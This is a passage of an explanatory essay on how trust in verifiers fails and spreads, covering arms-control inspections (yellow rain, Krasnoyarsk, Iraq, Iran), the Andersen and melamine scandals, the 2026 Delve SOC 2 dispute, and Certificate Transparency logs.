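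*The "Yellow Rain" Controversy* (Tucker, 2001) reviews the public evidence. Refugees from Laos, mostly from the Hmong minority, described aircraft releasing an oily yellow liquid that sounded like rain when it landed. By the end of 1981, they had reported 260 attacks and at least 6,500 deaths. Chester Mirocha of the University of Minnesota found three toxins on leaf and stem fragments from Cambodia, and a Rutgers University scientist found toxins in powder from Laos. American officials said the toxins did not occur naturally in the region in such amounts and combinations.

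In January 1982 a British government scientist examined some of the samples under a microscope and found that they were mostly pollen. American officials then proposed that the attackers had added pollen to carry the toxins into victims' lungs, and one of them called it "a very clever, clever mixture".

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist, and several colleagues thought there was a simpler explanation, that the yellow spots were bee droppings. The pollen grains were hollow, as if bees had digested them, and neighboring spots on the same leaf contained different kinds of pollen, which would be odd if the spots came from one manufactured batch. In Thailand in 1984, Meselson and two bee specialists watched swarms, flying almost too high to see, drop hundreds of thousands of yellow spots over an acre or more.

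Other laboratories could not confirm the toxins. A US Army laboratory found none in more than 80 environmental samples. British scientists found none in about 50 more, or in 20 samples of blood and urine. The British samples included portions of samples in which Mirocha had reported toxins. Defenders of the charge replied that many samples had been stored for months, and a US Navy researcher showed that the toxins can disappear from a leaf's surface in less than a week. Such decay could explain why the other laboratories found nothing, but it would also prevent anyone from rechecking the positive results.

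The refugees' accounts also weakened when a team from the State and Defense Departments questioned some of the same people again between 1983 and 1985 and found little or no confirmation. The original interviewers had asked questions that assumed attacks had happened, and had let Hmong military leaders choose whom they met. UN experts could not settle the matter because Laos and Vietnam refused to let them visit the alleged attack sites. In December 1982 the experts reported that the allegations were unproven, but said they could not disregard the circumstantial evidence.

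Almost every finding was consistent with both theories. When reports of lethal attacks declined in 1983, the Reagan administration concluded that its pressure on Moscow had worked. Meselson's group answered that reports would also have declined if no attacks had ever happened and American interviewers had stopped believing every story. Both sides interpreted the news to fit what they already thought, as people with firm views on genetically modified food did in the experiments on trust.

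Allied governments also disagreed. Britain, Canada and France publicly supported the charge, while Australia openly doubted it. Most other countries that investigated kept quiet, partly because they feared damaging future arms control talks. At his 1991 confirmation hearing to head the CIA, Robert Gates admitted that the agency's claim about Afghanistan had been false. But when Tucker wrote ten years later, the United States had still not withdrawn the charge about Southeast Asia.

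The evidence that the yellow spots were bee droppings is strong, but it doesn't rule out every kind of chemical attack, and Tucker considers it an open question whether some other agent was used. The case for toxins is much weaker, since it depends on laboratory results that other laboratories could not repeat and on intelligence that officials refused to release.

The convention had no verification regime for the affair to destroy, but the affair encouraged diplomats to agree on procedures in advance. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 gives inspectors the right to enter the area of an alleged attack, take samples, visit hospitals and refugee camps, and interview possible victims. Tucker thinks investigators would have been much more likely to resolve the charges promptly if such rules had existed and Laos and Vietnam had obeyed them. Agreements between states on AI would need similar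 rules for ambiguous findings.

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

In July 1983, American analysts spotted a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 severely limited American and Soviet missile defenses, so that neither country could strike first and expect to block the retaliation. The treaty required new early-warning radars to be at the edge of the country and face outward, because one in the interior might also help guide defensive missiles. The Krasnoyarsk radar was more than 700 kilometers from the nearest border, which lay to the south, and it faced northeast.

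Nobody could deny that the radar existed, since one of its buildings was eventually 270 feet tall, so the argument was about its purpose. According to *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018), Soviet negotiators maintained that the radar would track objects in space, which the treaty allowed, and that nobody could judge compliance until it was working. Its design and position were poorly suited to space tracking, and even critics of the Reagan administration's compliance policy found the explanation unconvincing.

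Americans still disagreed about how serious the violation was. In January 1984 President Reagan told Congress that the radar was "almost certainly" a violation. A year later he dropped the qualifier and added that the Soviet Union might be preparing to defend its whole territory. The CIA concluded in 1986 that the radar's main purpose was to detect and track missiles, filling a gap in the Soviet warning network. Members of Congress who visited in 1987 agreed that it was for early warning, but thought construction was not far enough along to count as a violation. NATO allies accepted that the radar was illegal but were not persuaded that it was part of a nationwide defense. Soviet officials responded by accusing the United States of breaking the treaty with its own radars in Greenland and Britain.

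The dispute ended in September 1989, when Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev promised to dismantle the radar without conditions. A month later his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, called it a "clear violation" and said the leadership had taken four years to discover the truth. Koch and colleagues do not believe it took that long, partly because Shevardnadze had signed guidance for Soviet negotiators on the radar in 1987. Former Soviet officials have said that the military knew the site was illegal but chose it because a legal one farther north, on permafrost, would have been harder and more expensive to build on. They had expected Washington to treat the breach as a technicality.

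The treaty survived the dispute and lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew for unrelated reasons. Reagan told Congress in March 1987 that compliance with old agreements was essential before any new ones. But that December, while the radar was still standing, he and Gorbachev signed a treaty eliminating a class of nuclear missiles. Both governments evidently wanted arms control enough to keep negotiating despite a known violation.

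It also helped that the Soviet Union could not hide the radar, so American satellites could follow its construction and later its demolition. The facts were no harder to establish after six years of argument, whereas yellow rain samples may have become useless within days.

### The nuclear program that inspectors missed

Before the 1991 Gulf War, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly inspected the nuclear material that Iraq declared and reported nothing wrong. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium for a bomb. After Iraq's defeat, the Security Council required it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. The IAEA took charge of the nuclear work, and a new body, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the rest. Both could inspect any site in Iraq without warning.

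Tucker (1996), in *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment*, explains how the IAEA uncovered the enrichment program that June. American intelligence analysts had also failed to recognize the program, although they had photographs of large saucer-shaped objects in Iraq. A human source helped the inspectors identify the objects as parts of calutrons, which use powerful electromagnets to separate uranium isotopes by weight. Few experts had expected anyone to use such an old method. Iraq claimed that its calutron plant at Tarmiya was a testing center for electrical transformers.

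This miss was unusually clear, because inspectors found the equipment itself and no government could plausibly dispute it. Yet governments gave the IAEA wider powers instead of abandoning it.

One reason is that the failure was clearly limited. Under the rules, inspectors had gone only to declared sites, so their measurements there still had value after the discovery. The discovery showed that a clean report on declared material was weak evidence about the rest of the country, and governments could fix that by changing the rules.

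Another reason is that governments had no substitute. Countries that had given up nuclear weapons wanted assurance about their neighbors, and no other organization had inspectors with a legal right to visit nuclear plants around the world. Browser makers, by contrast, could drop DigiNotar because hundreds of other companies issued certificates. The reform was partial, since the wider inspections apply only to states that agree to them.

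### How UNSCOM lost its independence

UNSCOM had to work against determined concealment. Iraq first claimed that only ten scientists had worked on biological weapons. UNSCOM noticed that Iraq had named top officials and technical staff but no middle managers, and it eventually identified more than 150 scientists and senior technicians. When inspectors caught a false statement, Iraq usually made another partial admission and called it complete. Its declarations came to resemble Western intelligence assessments, because officials worked out what the inspectors already knew and admitted only that. A declaration that matched an intelligence report therefore did not independently confirm it, or the reverse.

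UNSCOM depended on other governments, above all the United States, to find what Iraq was hiding. Governments lent it weapons experts for two weeks or more at a time. These experts were instructed to take no orders from their own governments, but Tucker, a former UNSCOM inspector, thought national interests influenced many of them, if only unconsciously. The United States lent a U-2 spy plane, and before each flight UNSCOM told the US government which places it wanted photographed. Intelligence agencies showed satellite pictures to UNSCOM's leaders and chief inspectors, but its analysts could not keep copies to check later.

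Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying. In December 1998, after UNSCOM reported that Iraq was still obstructing it, the inspectors left and the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days. A few weeks later, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's operations to eavesdrop on Iraqi security forces. Those forces both hid weapons and guarded President Saddam Hussein, so intercepts that helped inspectors find hidden documents could also have helped an air force find him.

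None of this showed that UNSCOM's findings were wrong. The plant it blew up in 1996 was a real biological weapons plant, as Iraqi documents confirmed. But those who rely on a verifier care whose side it is on as well as whether it is accurate. UNSCOM never returned to Iraq, and in December 1999 the Security Council replaced it with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), whose inspectors were UN employees.

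A verifier that refuses all help from intelligence agencies will often not know where to look. The IAEA, for example, found the calutrons with help from a human source. UNSCOM partly solved this problem by building up its own group of analysts, who by 1996 were choosing most of the sites for surprise inspections. This reduced its need for tips, but it still needed American aircraft.

### The inspectors that governments ignored in 2003

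UNMOVIC and the IAEA began inspections in Iraq in November 2002. By March 2003 they had found no stocks of chemical or biological weapons, but they had found missiles that exceeded the permitted range, which Iraq began to destroy. The head of the IAEA told the Security Council that he had no evidence of a revived nuclear program. Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, was more cautious. He said that Iraq had not accounted for all its old weapons, and he wanted several more months to work. The United States and Britain invaded on March 20, and the search for weapons afterward found no stockpiles. In 2005 an American commission concluded that U.S. intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" about Iraq's weapons.

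The two governments had some reason to discount a clean result, because Iraq had deceived inspectors for years. Suppose an official is 90 percent sure that Iraq has hidden weapons and gives inspectors only a 20 percent chance of finding them. If the inspectors find none, the official should still be about 88 percent sure. If the chance of finding them were 80 percent, the official's confidence should fall to 64 percent, and a colleague who started at 50 percent should end up at 17 percent. People who agree on what the inspectors found can therefore disagree about what it means, unless they first agree on how likely inspectors are to find hidden weapons.

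Inspection results could also have been used to test the intelligence. The United States promised UNMOVIC information that would incriminate Iraq, but Ifft reports that it did not deliver, either because it withheld some of the information or because there was none. A government should lose confidence in its sources if it names the sites it is surest about and inspectors find nothing there. The United States and Britain did not draw that conclusion before the invasion.

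Judging by their actions, two governments had lost trust in the Iraq inspections, but many others still relied on them. The inspections' reputation improved afterward. Ifft argues that, since the failure to find weapons, most of the world has trusted respected international bodies more than any single country.

### Failed verification or failed response

Each of these cases has two common readings, and they lead to different remedies.

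| Case | As a failure of verification | As a failure of political response |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow rain | Investigators could not reach the sites, and nobody had kept the samples secure | Washington made its accusation before other laboratories had confirmed the toxins |
| Krasnoyarsk | Analysts took a year or more to notice an enormous building | Washington threatened few consequences, and the radar stood for years |
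| Iraq before 1991 | Inspectors checked only what Iraq declared | Governments had given the inspectors too little power to look elsewhere |
| Iraq in 2003 | Inspectors could not prove that no weapons remained | Two governments went to war before the inspectors had finished |

The American strategist Fred Iklé made the classic case for the political reading in his 1961 article "After Detection—What?", arguing that catching a cheat achieves little unless other countries are willing to act. Roberts (2001) returned to the question and found that governments had since developed many political, economic and military tools for dealing with violations. But he thought several unresolved cases threatened the whole system of arms control, and he saw the great powers' ability to enforce treaties as the basis of their special status at the UN. North Korea illustrates the enforcement problem. The IAEA's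 board reported it to the UN for noncompliance in 2003, and the Security Council had still taken no action about two years later, when Ifft was writing.

Koch and colleagues also emphasize politics. They studied four violators, including North Korea and Germany after the First World War, and concluded that the most important factor may be which side cares more about the outcome. Krasnoyarsk was their only peaceful success, which they credit to steady American pressure and Gorbachev's desire for better relations with the West. They concede their sample is skewed because every case involved a violation. They also want stronger verification, and would replace Reagan's motto "trust but verify" with "verify but still don't trust".

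The political explanation fits Krasnoyarsk and Iraq in 2003 best. Analysts identified the radar long before it could operate, and the inspectors in Iraq were right to report that they had found no stockpiles. Iraq before 1991 was mainly a failure of verification, because governments had no finding to act on. With yellow rain, poor evidence and a premature accusation made each other worse.

Part of the disagreement is about how much proof a government needs. Douglas Feith, a former Reagan administration official, defended the yellow rain charge by arguing that people would have died if the government had waited for certainty, and that "the world is not a courtroom". Meselson's group replied that officials had skipped ordinary forensic checks and presented a hypothesis as a conclusion. Tucker proposes requiring stronger evidence for stronger responses. He would let a government voice concern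 or request an inspection if a violation is more likely than not, but would require something close to proof beyond reasonable doubt before other countries impose sanctions. He adds that any remaining doubt should come from the limits of good methods, not careless work.

### Inspections in Iran in late 2026

The dispute over Iran is more about access than about any mistake by inspectors. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran has not let the IAEA back into them since. In the three months before the agency's board met in November 2026, inspectors visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026).

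The most serious gap concerns a stockpile of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, a short technical step from the 90 percent that weapons typically use. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that the IAEA would normally verify such material every month, and that its head, Rafael Grossi, has said the stockpile could be enough for as many as ten bombs. Inspectors have also never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on June 12, 2025. They had planned to visit it the next day, when the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

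A settlement seemed closer in June 2026, four months into a new war between the United States and Iran. The two countries signed a memorandum on ending the war, and Grossi announced that inspectors would visit the enrichment sites. Iran replied that the inspectors could come only after a final deal, according to the Associated Press's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026). By November the talks were deadlocked.

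Both sides say they support inspections. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at the November board meeting and said no technical obstacle prevented the inspectors from returning. Iran answered that countries that valued inspections would not have bombed sites already under inspection. It asked whether the demand for immediate access was anything but "an attempt to gather intelligence for a renewed attack", according to Dunya News' *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). On November 29 Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, repeated that the agency must first condemn the attacks. *Iran's Nuclear Standoff* (Rahman, 2026) reports that he otherwise had no objection to readmitting inspectors to every site.

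Iran's argument resembles Iraq's complaint about UNSCOM, although these reports contain no evidence that the IAEA has passed targeting information to anyone. Iran's fear may be sincere and also a convenient reason to keep inspectors away from the uranium. Outsiders can't tell which matters more, because Iran would give the same explanation in either case.

The Western governments still accept the IAEA's results and cite its reports against Iran, but they are getting very few new ones. The agency has lost what it calls continuity of knowledge, the unbroken record of where material has been since inspectors last measured it. If inspectors return and some of the uranium is missing, they may be unable to establish whether the bombing buried it or Iran moved it.

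## How doubt spreads from one verifier to others

Governments that doubted the IAEA had no other inspectorate to turn to. Companies that need an audit can usually choose among several firms, so when one firm fails, investors must decide whether to doubt only that firm, every company it checked, or its rivals too. Investors kept accepting audits from Arthur Andersen's rivals after Enron collapsed in 2001, but many parents in China refused every domestic brand of infant formula for years after the 2008 milk scandal.

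### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, a Houston energy trading company, used partnerships to hide debt and inflate its profits. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, approved its accounts. Enron filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. On January 10, 2002, Andersen admitted that its staff had destroyed documents about the audit, and Enron dismissed the firm a week later, according to Fox News' *Andersen* (2015).

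CNN/Money's *CEO* (2002) reports that Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, conceded on January 28 that the firm had lost business. He said people who knew the firm well were staying, but those who knew it less well had become reluctant to hire it. Prosecutors indicted Andersen in March, a jury convicted it of obstructing justice in June, and it gave up auditing public companies that August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. In *Rush to judgment*, Morrison (2004) argues that people blamed Andersen for Enron's collapse before they had enough facts to judge.

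The clients' departure is weaker evidence of lost trust than it seems. A convicted firm could not go on auditing public companies, so even satisfied clients had good reason to leave. Rivals also took over whole Andersen offices, along with their accountants, which suggests they did not think all those accountants were incompetent. Researchers looked at share prices from before the indictment to find out whether investors had lost trust in Andersen's work.

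### Share prices as a measure of trust

If investors think an auditor's work is less reliable than they had supposed, they should pay less for shares in its other clients. An event study measures this by comparing what a share did with what the market as a whole would predict:

abnormal return = actual return − predicted return

Suppose a company's shares usually move 1.2 percent for every 1 percent move in the market. If the market falls 2 percent over three days, the predicted return is −2.4 percent. If the shares actually fall 4 percent, the abnormal return is −1.6 percent. A single company's shares can fall for many reasons, so researchers average abnormal returns across many companies, expecting the effects of unrelated news to cancel out.

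Chaney and Philipich (2002), in *Shredded Reputation*, applied this method to the three days after Andersen admitted the shredding. Andersen's other clients had significantly negative abnormal returns, and those of the Houston office, which had audited Enron, did worse than the rest. The average client lost $37.1 million in market value. Nelson, Price and Rountree (2008), in *The market reaction to Arthur Andersen's role in the Enron scandal*, multiplied this average by 284 clients to get a total loss of more than $10 billion. Chaney and Philipich could not show that investors also worried about Andersen's independence, since clients that paid it more for consulting and other non-audit work did not do measurably worse.

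### Shredded documents or cheaper oil

Oil prices fell sharply over the same three days. Nelson and colleagues found that this fall, combined with the industries Andersen's clients were in, produced significantly lower returns for those clients than for clients of the other large firms. It also produced lower returns for the Houston office's clients than for Andersen's clients elsewhere.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that 20 percent of Andersen's clients were energy companies, compared with 10 percent of its rivals' clients, and that energy shares fell 5 percent more than the market. The shares of Andersen's clients would then do half a percentage point worse on average than those of its rivals' clients, even if no investor had considered who the auditor was. If 60 percent of the Houston clients were energy companies, their shares would do two points worse than those of Andersen's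 clients overall. Averaging over hundreds of companies doesn't remove this error, because the same news affects many of them at once.

The oil explanation is more convincing because it accounts for the Houston result, which had looked like the best evidence that investors were reacting to the audit failure. Nelson and colleagues also examined two other Enron-related events and found little sign of reputational loss. But they did not show that investors still trusted Andersen, since a small loss of trust would be hard to detect in a week when oil prices were moving so much.

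Investors would have had some reason to be suspicious of Arthur Andersen's Houston office. *Did Houston clients of Arthur Andersen recognize publicly available bad news* compares the office's clients with Houston companies that used other large auditors, which removes much of the difference in industries. The Houston office's clients were slower to reflect bad news in their earnings. Andersen's clients as a whole had not corrected their accounts unusually often, so the problem may have been largely limited to Houston.

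Later evidence suggests that bad news about an auditor affects its clients somewhat. *Does the Business Press Inform Investors of the Value of Big 4 Audits?* (2020) examines negative press coverage of the four large firms that remained after Andersen collapsed. More negative coverage was associated with lower client share prices that day, weaker market reactions to clients' earnings, and more shareholder votes against keeping the auditor. These are correlations, but a single fall in oil prices is less likely to explain them.

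### Whether rival auditors lost credibility

Most studies of Andersen's rivals found little effect, according to the review by Doogar, Sougiannis and Xie (2007) in *Auditor Credibility Impairment Spillovers*. Chaney and Philipich found no reliable loss among clients of the other large firms, and Callen and Morel reached the same conclusion for October 2001 to January 2002. In Callen and Morel's sample, Andersen's clients lost 4 percent more than other companies over the Enron-related events of those months, though even the fall for Andersen's clients was only marginally significant. Asthana, Balsam and Krishnan found losses among rivals' clients around the shredding admission, but these had little to do with how much each client needed a credible audit.

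Event studies are poorly suited to detecting a loss of trust in all auditors. If investors came to doubt every set of audited accounts, the whole market would fall, and the returns predicted from the market's movement would already include much of the damage.

Doogar and colleagues thought that earlier studies had also started too late. In June 2001, four months before Enron began to collapse, American regulators had fined Andersen $7 million over its audits of Waste Management, a garbage company. Doogar and colleagues examined 25 periods of bad news about Andersen's audits of Waste Management, Sunbeam and Enron. In 12 of them, eight of which came before October 2001, companies had negative abnormal returns whoever their auditor was. The strongest reaction was to the fine. Companies with weaker accounts lost more, as one would expect if investors had become less confident in audits generally.

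This evidence has problems too. The study's 12 periods were selected because returns were negative, so some may have contained unrelated bad news. The stated reason for this choice is that the study was meant to test whether spillovers ever happen, not how often. But companies with weak accounts tend to suffer more from many kinds of bad news. The implied loss, about 5 percent of the market or $475 billion, is probably too high, because abnormal returns are measured against the market, and the large companies that make up most of its value can't all fall behind it.

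Losing a kind of insurance couldn't explain the whole $10 billion fall in share prices that Chaney and Philipich attributed to Andersen's reputation. Shareholders can sue an auditor after a fraud, so an auditor close to ruin is worth less to them. But Doogar and colleagues estimate that all five large firms together could not have paid $9.5 billion.

### China's melamine scandal

In September 2008, Chinese authorities acknowledged that infant formula from Sanlu, one of the country's largest dairies, contained melamine, an industrial chemical. About 300,000 children fell ill and at least six died. Suppliers had watered down milk and added melamine to hide the dilution. The standard protein test measures nitrogen, and melamine contains a lot of it, so the diluted milk passed.

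Inspectors then tested formula from 109 producers and found melamine in products from 22 of them, or about one in five. Government approval didn't help parents identify safe brands, because the national quality inspectorate had exempted Sanlu and other well-known brands from routine inspection. Any parent who could get an alternative had good reason to refuse all Chinese formula.

Soon after the 2008 scandal, laboratories could test formula for melamine directly, but many Chinese parents kept buying foreign brands. In 2013, travelers from the mainland were still buying so much formula in Hong Kong that its government limited each person leaving to two cans. The 2008 scandal does not account for all of this distrust, because other contamination at large dairies in 2011 and 2012 had given parents new reasons to worry. Still, Chinese parents who wanted a safer product looked abroad for it, whereas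 investors after Enron moved from one American auditor to another.

### Shared methods, categories and supervisors

The motorist whose confidence in her county's inspectors fell from 95 to 49 percent after one miss can show how far doubt should spread. Suppose the miss had happened in a neighboring county instead. Let *c* be the chance that the two counties' inspectors are equally good or bad because of something they share, such as their training. Otherwise, their quality is unrelated. Her confidence in her own inspectors becomes

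49*c* + 95(1 − *c*) percent

Her confidence falls only to 90 percent if *c* is 10 percent, but to 72 percent if *c* is 50 percent. Verifiers can share a method, a category or a supervisor, and each of these links can spread doubt in a different way.

When verifiers share a method, a flaw in it can affect all of them. Every dairy inspector who measured nitrogen could miss melamine, however honest and careful. Doogar and colleagues point out that American auditors hold the same professional qualification, follow the same auditing and accounting standards, and often move between firms. To stop this kind of doubt, someone has to show that another verifier uses a test without the flaw, or repeat the check with such a test. Testing milk directly for melamine did this.

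Doubt can also spread through a category when relying parties can't tell its members apart. They may judge all Chinese dairies, for example, by the one that failed. Visible differences between members are the main protection against this, as in the experiments where people learned that states' algorithms came from different contractors. Such differences may also help protect doctors in general when one doctor makes a mistake.

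Companies choosing an auditor distinguish between a firm's offices, and between industries within an office. Francis, Mehta and Zhao (2015), in *Consequences of Audit Office Reputation Shocks*, studied 237 cases in which a major client chose to leave an audit office. The office's other clients in the same industry were 66 percent more likely to dismiss it the next year than clients of offices without such a loss. The study found no sign of further departures among the office's clients in other industries or at the firm's other offices. These were ordinary changes of auditor rather than scandals, so doubt might spread further after an exposed failure.

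Relying parties who judge verifiers by visible differences, such as their names, may switch to one with the same fault. Two auditors with different names may use the same checklist, and a foreign dairy may rely on the same protein test.

When verifiers share a supervisor, doubt about one spreads to the others because a supervisor that wrongly approved one may have wrongly approved others. Its approval becomes weaker evidence for all of them. After Enron, the United States replaced the accounting profession's own oversight of public-company auditors with supervision by a new board. A supervisor can limit the doubt by finding faults itself and publishing results for each verifier, so that relying parties can tell which ones passed.

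### Delve and the market for security reports

A dispute in 2026 involved all three of these connections. Companies that buy software often ask the seller for a SOC 2 report, which gives an independent accounting firm's opinion on the seller's security controls. The startup Delve sells software that helps companies prepare for these audits, and it also connects them with auditors. On March 18, an anonymous group of Delve clients accused it of faking compliance for hundreds of companies, according to Channel Insider's *Delve Compliance Scandal Exposes AI Vendor Risk Gaps*.

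In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026) draws on a leaked spreadsheet and leaked reports to allege that the company Delve supplied ready-made evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never happened, and wrote the auditors' conclusions before the auditors had reviewed anything. The group also says that more than 99 percent of Delve's clients over the previous six months had used one of two audit firms, Accorp or Gradient. If these allegations are right, hundreds of separate reports provided little more assurance than a single check.

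Delve denied the accusations. According to TechInformed, it said on March 20 that it does not conduct audits and that independent, licensed auditors issue all final reports. Four days later it offered customers free repeat audits. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that the company attributed the similarities between reports to standard industry templates. In Kaushik's *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, the company's chief executive apologized for falling short of its own standards and said it was removing some audit firms from its network.

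Several clients left Delve but still wanted the same kind of report. Inc. names Wispr Flow, Lovable and 11x among those moving to rival platforms. LiteLLM's chief executive, Dholakia, announced in *LiteLLM + Vanta* that the software company had hired Vanta, a competitor of Delve. In *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available*, LiteLLM tells customers that a new report is ready, this time validated by an independent auditor.

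Some commentators expected doubt to spread to SOC 2 reports generally. Corporate Compliance Insights argued that buyers' automatic trust in them was now in question. In August, RISCPoint's *The SOC 2 Industry Is Facing an Arthur Andersen Moment* (2026), a vendor's press release, warned that the market was repeating the mistakes that destroyed Andersen. But in June, *SOC 2 Compliance Is Reshaping Enterprise Procurement* (Underhill, 2026) reported that large buyers were relying more on these audits. This is better evidence than predictions of collapse, though buyers may keep requesting reports they no longer find very convincing. Nobody appears to have measured how often buyers now reject SOC 2 reports.

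The AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, runs a peer-review program in which accountants check other firms' work. In May 2026, the program warned its reviewers that looking at a single SOC 2 file is often not enough, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. It told reviewers who suspect a problem to select several files, often about five, and look for identical risk assessments, sample sizes or tests. Each report might look reasonable on its own, and only a comparison would reveal that an auditor had issued the same one to every client. The article does not mention Delve, and the journal had already warned in February that promises of "fast and easy" reports threatened the reports' credibility.

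Delve's competitors had an interest in showing that auditors differ. Eight days after the accusations, Secureframe, which sells a rival platform, published *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Rubbinaccio, 2026) on its website. The article analyzes peer-review records for 261 firms that issue SOC 2 reports. Such records could help buyers avoid bad auditors, but a clean record may be based on a review of just one file, which the AICPA now considers inadequate in many cases.

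The AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company are also piloting a certification for AI systems and agents, which the AICPA expects to launch fully in early 2027, according to the Journal of Accountancy. Buyers who doubt the AICPA's supervision of SOC 2 audits would have some reason to doubt these certificates too, even if different auditors issue them using different tests.

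## Public logs and paper ballots

The companies that bought security reports from Delve's auditors could not check the work themselves, so when they doubted it they could only look for an auditor with a better reputation. Certificate Transparency, which Google engineers developed after the certificate breaches of 2011, records website certificates in public logs, where anyone can look for false ones. Similarly, some American states keep paper ballots and compare a random sample of them with the machines' count. Both designs let people who distrust the verifier find failures and work out how far they extend, though neither design prevents failures.

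### How a public log works

Anyone can read a certificate log, and its operator can add entries but can't change old ones without leaving evidence. Google launched the first log in March 2013, according to Certificate Transparency's *Our Story*. An authority that issues a certificate sends it to one or more logs. Each log's operator returns a signed timestamp, a promise to add the certificate within a set period. The website presents these timestamps along with its certificate. Chrome rejects certificates issued after April 30, 2018, if they have no timestamps, and Apple does the same for those issued after October 15 of that year.

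*Our Story* describes a community of volunteers and companies that watch the logs. *Merkle Tree Certificate Post-Quantum PKI for Kubernetes and Cloud-Native 5G/B5G Core* (2026) divides the work between monitors and auditors. Monitors read new entries and warn website owners about certificates they never ordered. Auditors check that operators keep their promises and don't alter old entries.

An auditor doesn't have to reread the whole log, because the operator arranges the entries in a hash tree. A hash function turns any file into a short number, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different number. Real logs use hashes so long that nobody knows how to find two files with the same one. A toy version, much too weak for real use, combines two numbers by multiplying the left one by 3 and the right one by 7, adding the results, and keeping the last two digits.

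Suppose a log holds four certificates, A, B, C and D, with hashes of 12, 45, 71 and 30.

| Step | Calculation | Last two digits |
|---|---|---|
| Combine A and B | 3 × 12 + 7 × 45 = 351 | 51 |
| Combine C and D | 3 × 71 + 7 × 30 = 423 | 23 |
| Combine those two results | 3 × 51 + 7 × 23 = 314 | 14 |

The operator signs and publishes the final number, 14, which is the root of the tree. To prove that C is in the log, the operator gives an auditor two numbers, 30 for D and 51 for the pair A and B. The auditor hashes certificate C herself and gets 71. She combines 71 with 30 to get 23, then combines 51 with 23 to get 14, which matches the published root. In a log of a billion certificates, the same proof would take about 30 numbers.

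If the operator secretly replaces B with a different certificate whose hash is 46, A and the new certificate combine to 58, and the root becomes 35. Anyone who saved the old root can see that something has changed.

The root also changes when the operator honestly adds certificates, so auditors need a way to distinguish additions from alterations. Suppose four new certificates combine to 60. The new root is 3 × 14 + 7 × 60 = 462, shortened to 62. An auditor who saved the old root of 14 needs only 60 to calculate the new root and confirm that the first four entries are unchanged. Auditors can therefore check the log's whole history by keeping a single number.

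A dishonest operator could still show one version of the log to its victims and another to everyone else. Izenpe, a Spanish authority that also ran a log, accidentally produced two versions of its log after using its real signing key for testing. It lost its status as a log operator after the mistake became known in 2016.

To catch operators who do this deliberately, Chrome has an opt-in program that checks a sample of the certificates its users encounter against the logs. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) gives the probability of detecting a hidden certificate as

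1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

where *p* is the chance that the program checks a given certificate and *n* is the number of times an attacker presents a false one to participating users. If the program checked one certificate in 10,000, an attack on 30,000 of these users would have a 95 percent chance of discovery, but an attack on 100 would have only a 1 percent chance. Sampling is therefore good protection against mass surveillance like the attack in Iran, but poor protection for a single journalist.

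### Symantec's test certificates and WoSign's false dates

In 2015 Google's log monitor found that Symantec had issued a google.com certificate that Google had not ordered. At the time, Symantec and two other companies accounted for about three quarters of the certificates in use on the public web. Ayer reports in *What Will Happen to WoSign?* that Symantec had issued more than 100 "test" certificates for 76 domains without the owners' permission. In response, Google required Symantec to log every certificate it issued from June 2016.

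In 2017 Ayer, whose company SSLMate monitors the logs, found more than 100 other certificates that Symantec had issued without proper checks. According to SSLMate's *Timeline of Certificate Authority Failures*, the investigation that followed uncovered further misconduct, and all the major platforms stopped trusting Symantec.

The logs also helped expose WoSign, a Chinese authority. Browsers were due to reject certificates issued after January 1, 2016 that used SHA-1, an outdated hash function. WoSign kept issuing them but dated them December 2015. Mozilla identified three with log timestamps after January 1. WoSign chose the date on each certificate, but the log operator supplied the timestamp, so the mismatch was strong evidence of backdating. The PKI Consortium (2016), an industry group, reports that WoSign first denied the allegations, then admitted to backdating 64 certificates after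 Mozilla found forensic evidence.

Other failures at WoSign were discovered without the logs. Stephen Schrauger, who administered med.ucf.edu for a Florida university, found in 2015 that WoSign had given him a certificate for the university's main site as well. He then used the same flaw to get two certificates for GitHub. WoSign learned of these but did not tell browser makers, and its annual audit did not mention the incident. More than a year later, GitHub's security team reported an unauthorized WoSign certificate to Google, according to Google (2016).

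Mozilla also stopped accepting audits from Ernst & Young's Hong Kong office, which had audited WoSign. Doubt about a verifier had led to doubt about its auditor, but Mozilla did not reject the firm's audits worldwide.

### Penalties short of removal

After DigiNotar, browser makers developed penalties that let an authority keep some of its business. Ayer describes several of them.

| Authority | What happened | Penalty |
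|---|---|---|
| TURKTRUST, 2013 | It mistakenly gave two customers the power to issue certificates for any site | Google stopped accepting its extended validation certificates |
| ANSSI, a French government agency, 2013 | It issued a certificate that someone used to intercept encrypted traffic | Google and Mozilla accepted its certificates only for French domains |
| India CCA, 2014 | It found four false certificates after a breach, but Google knew of more | Google accepted its certificates only for certain Indian domains |
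| CNNIC, a Chinese authority, 2015 | It let an outside company issue certificates, which the company used to intercept traffic | Google and Mozilla accepted only its existing certificates |
| Symantec, 2015 | It issued test certificates without permission | Google required it to log all new certificates |

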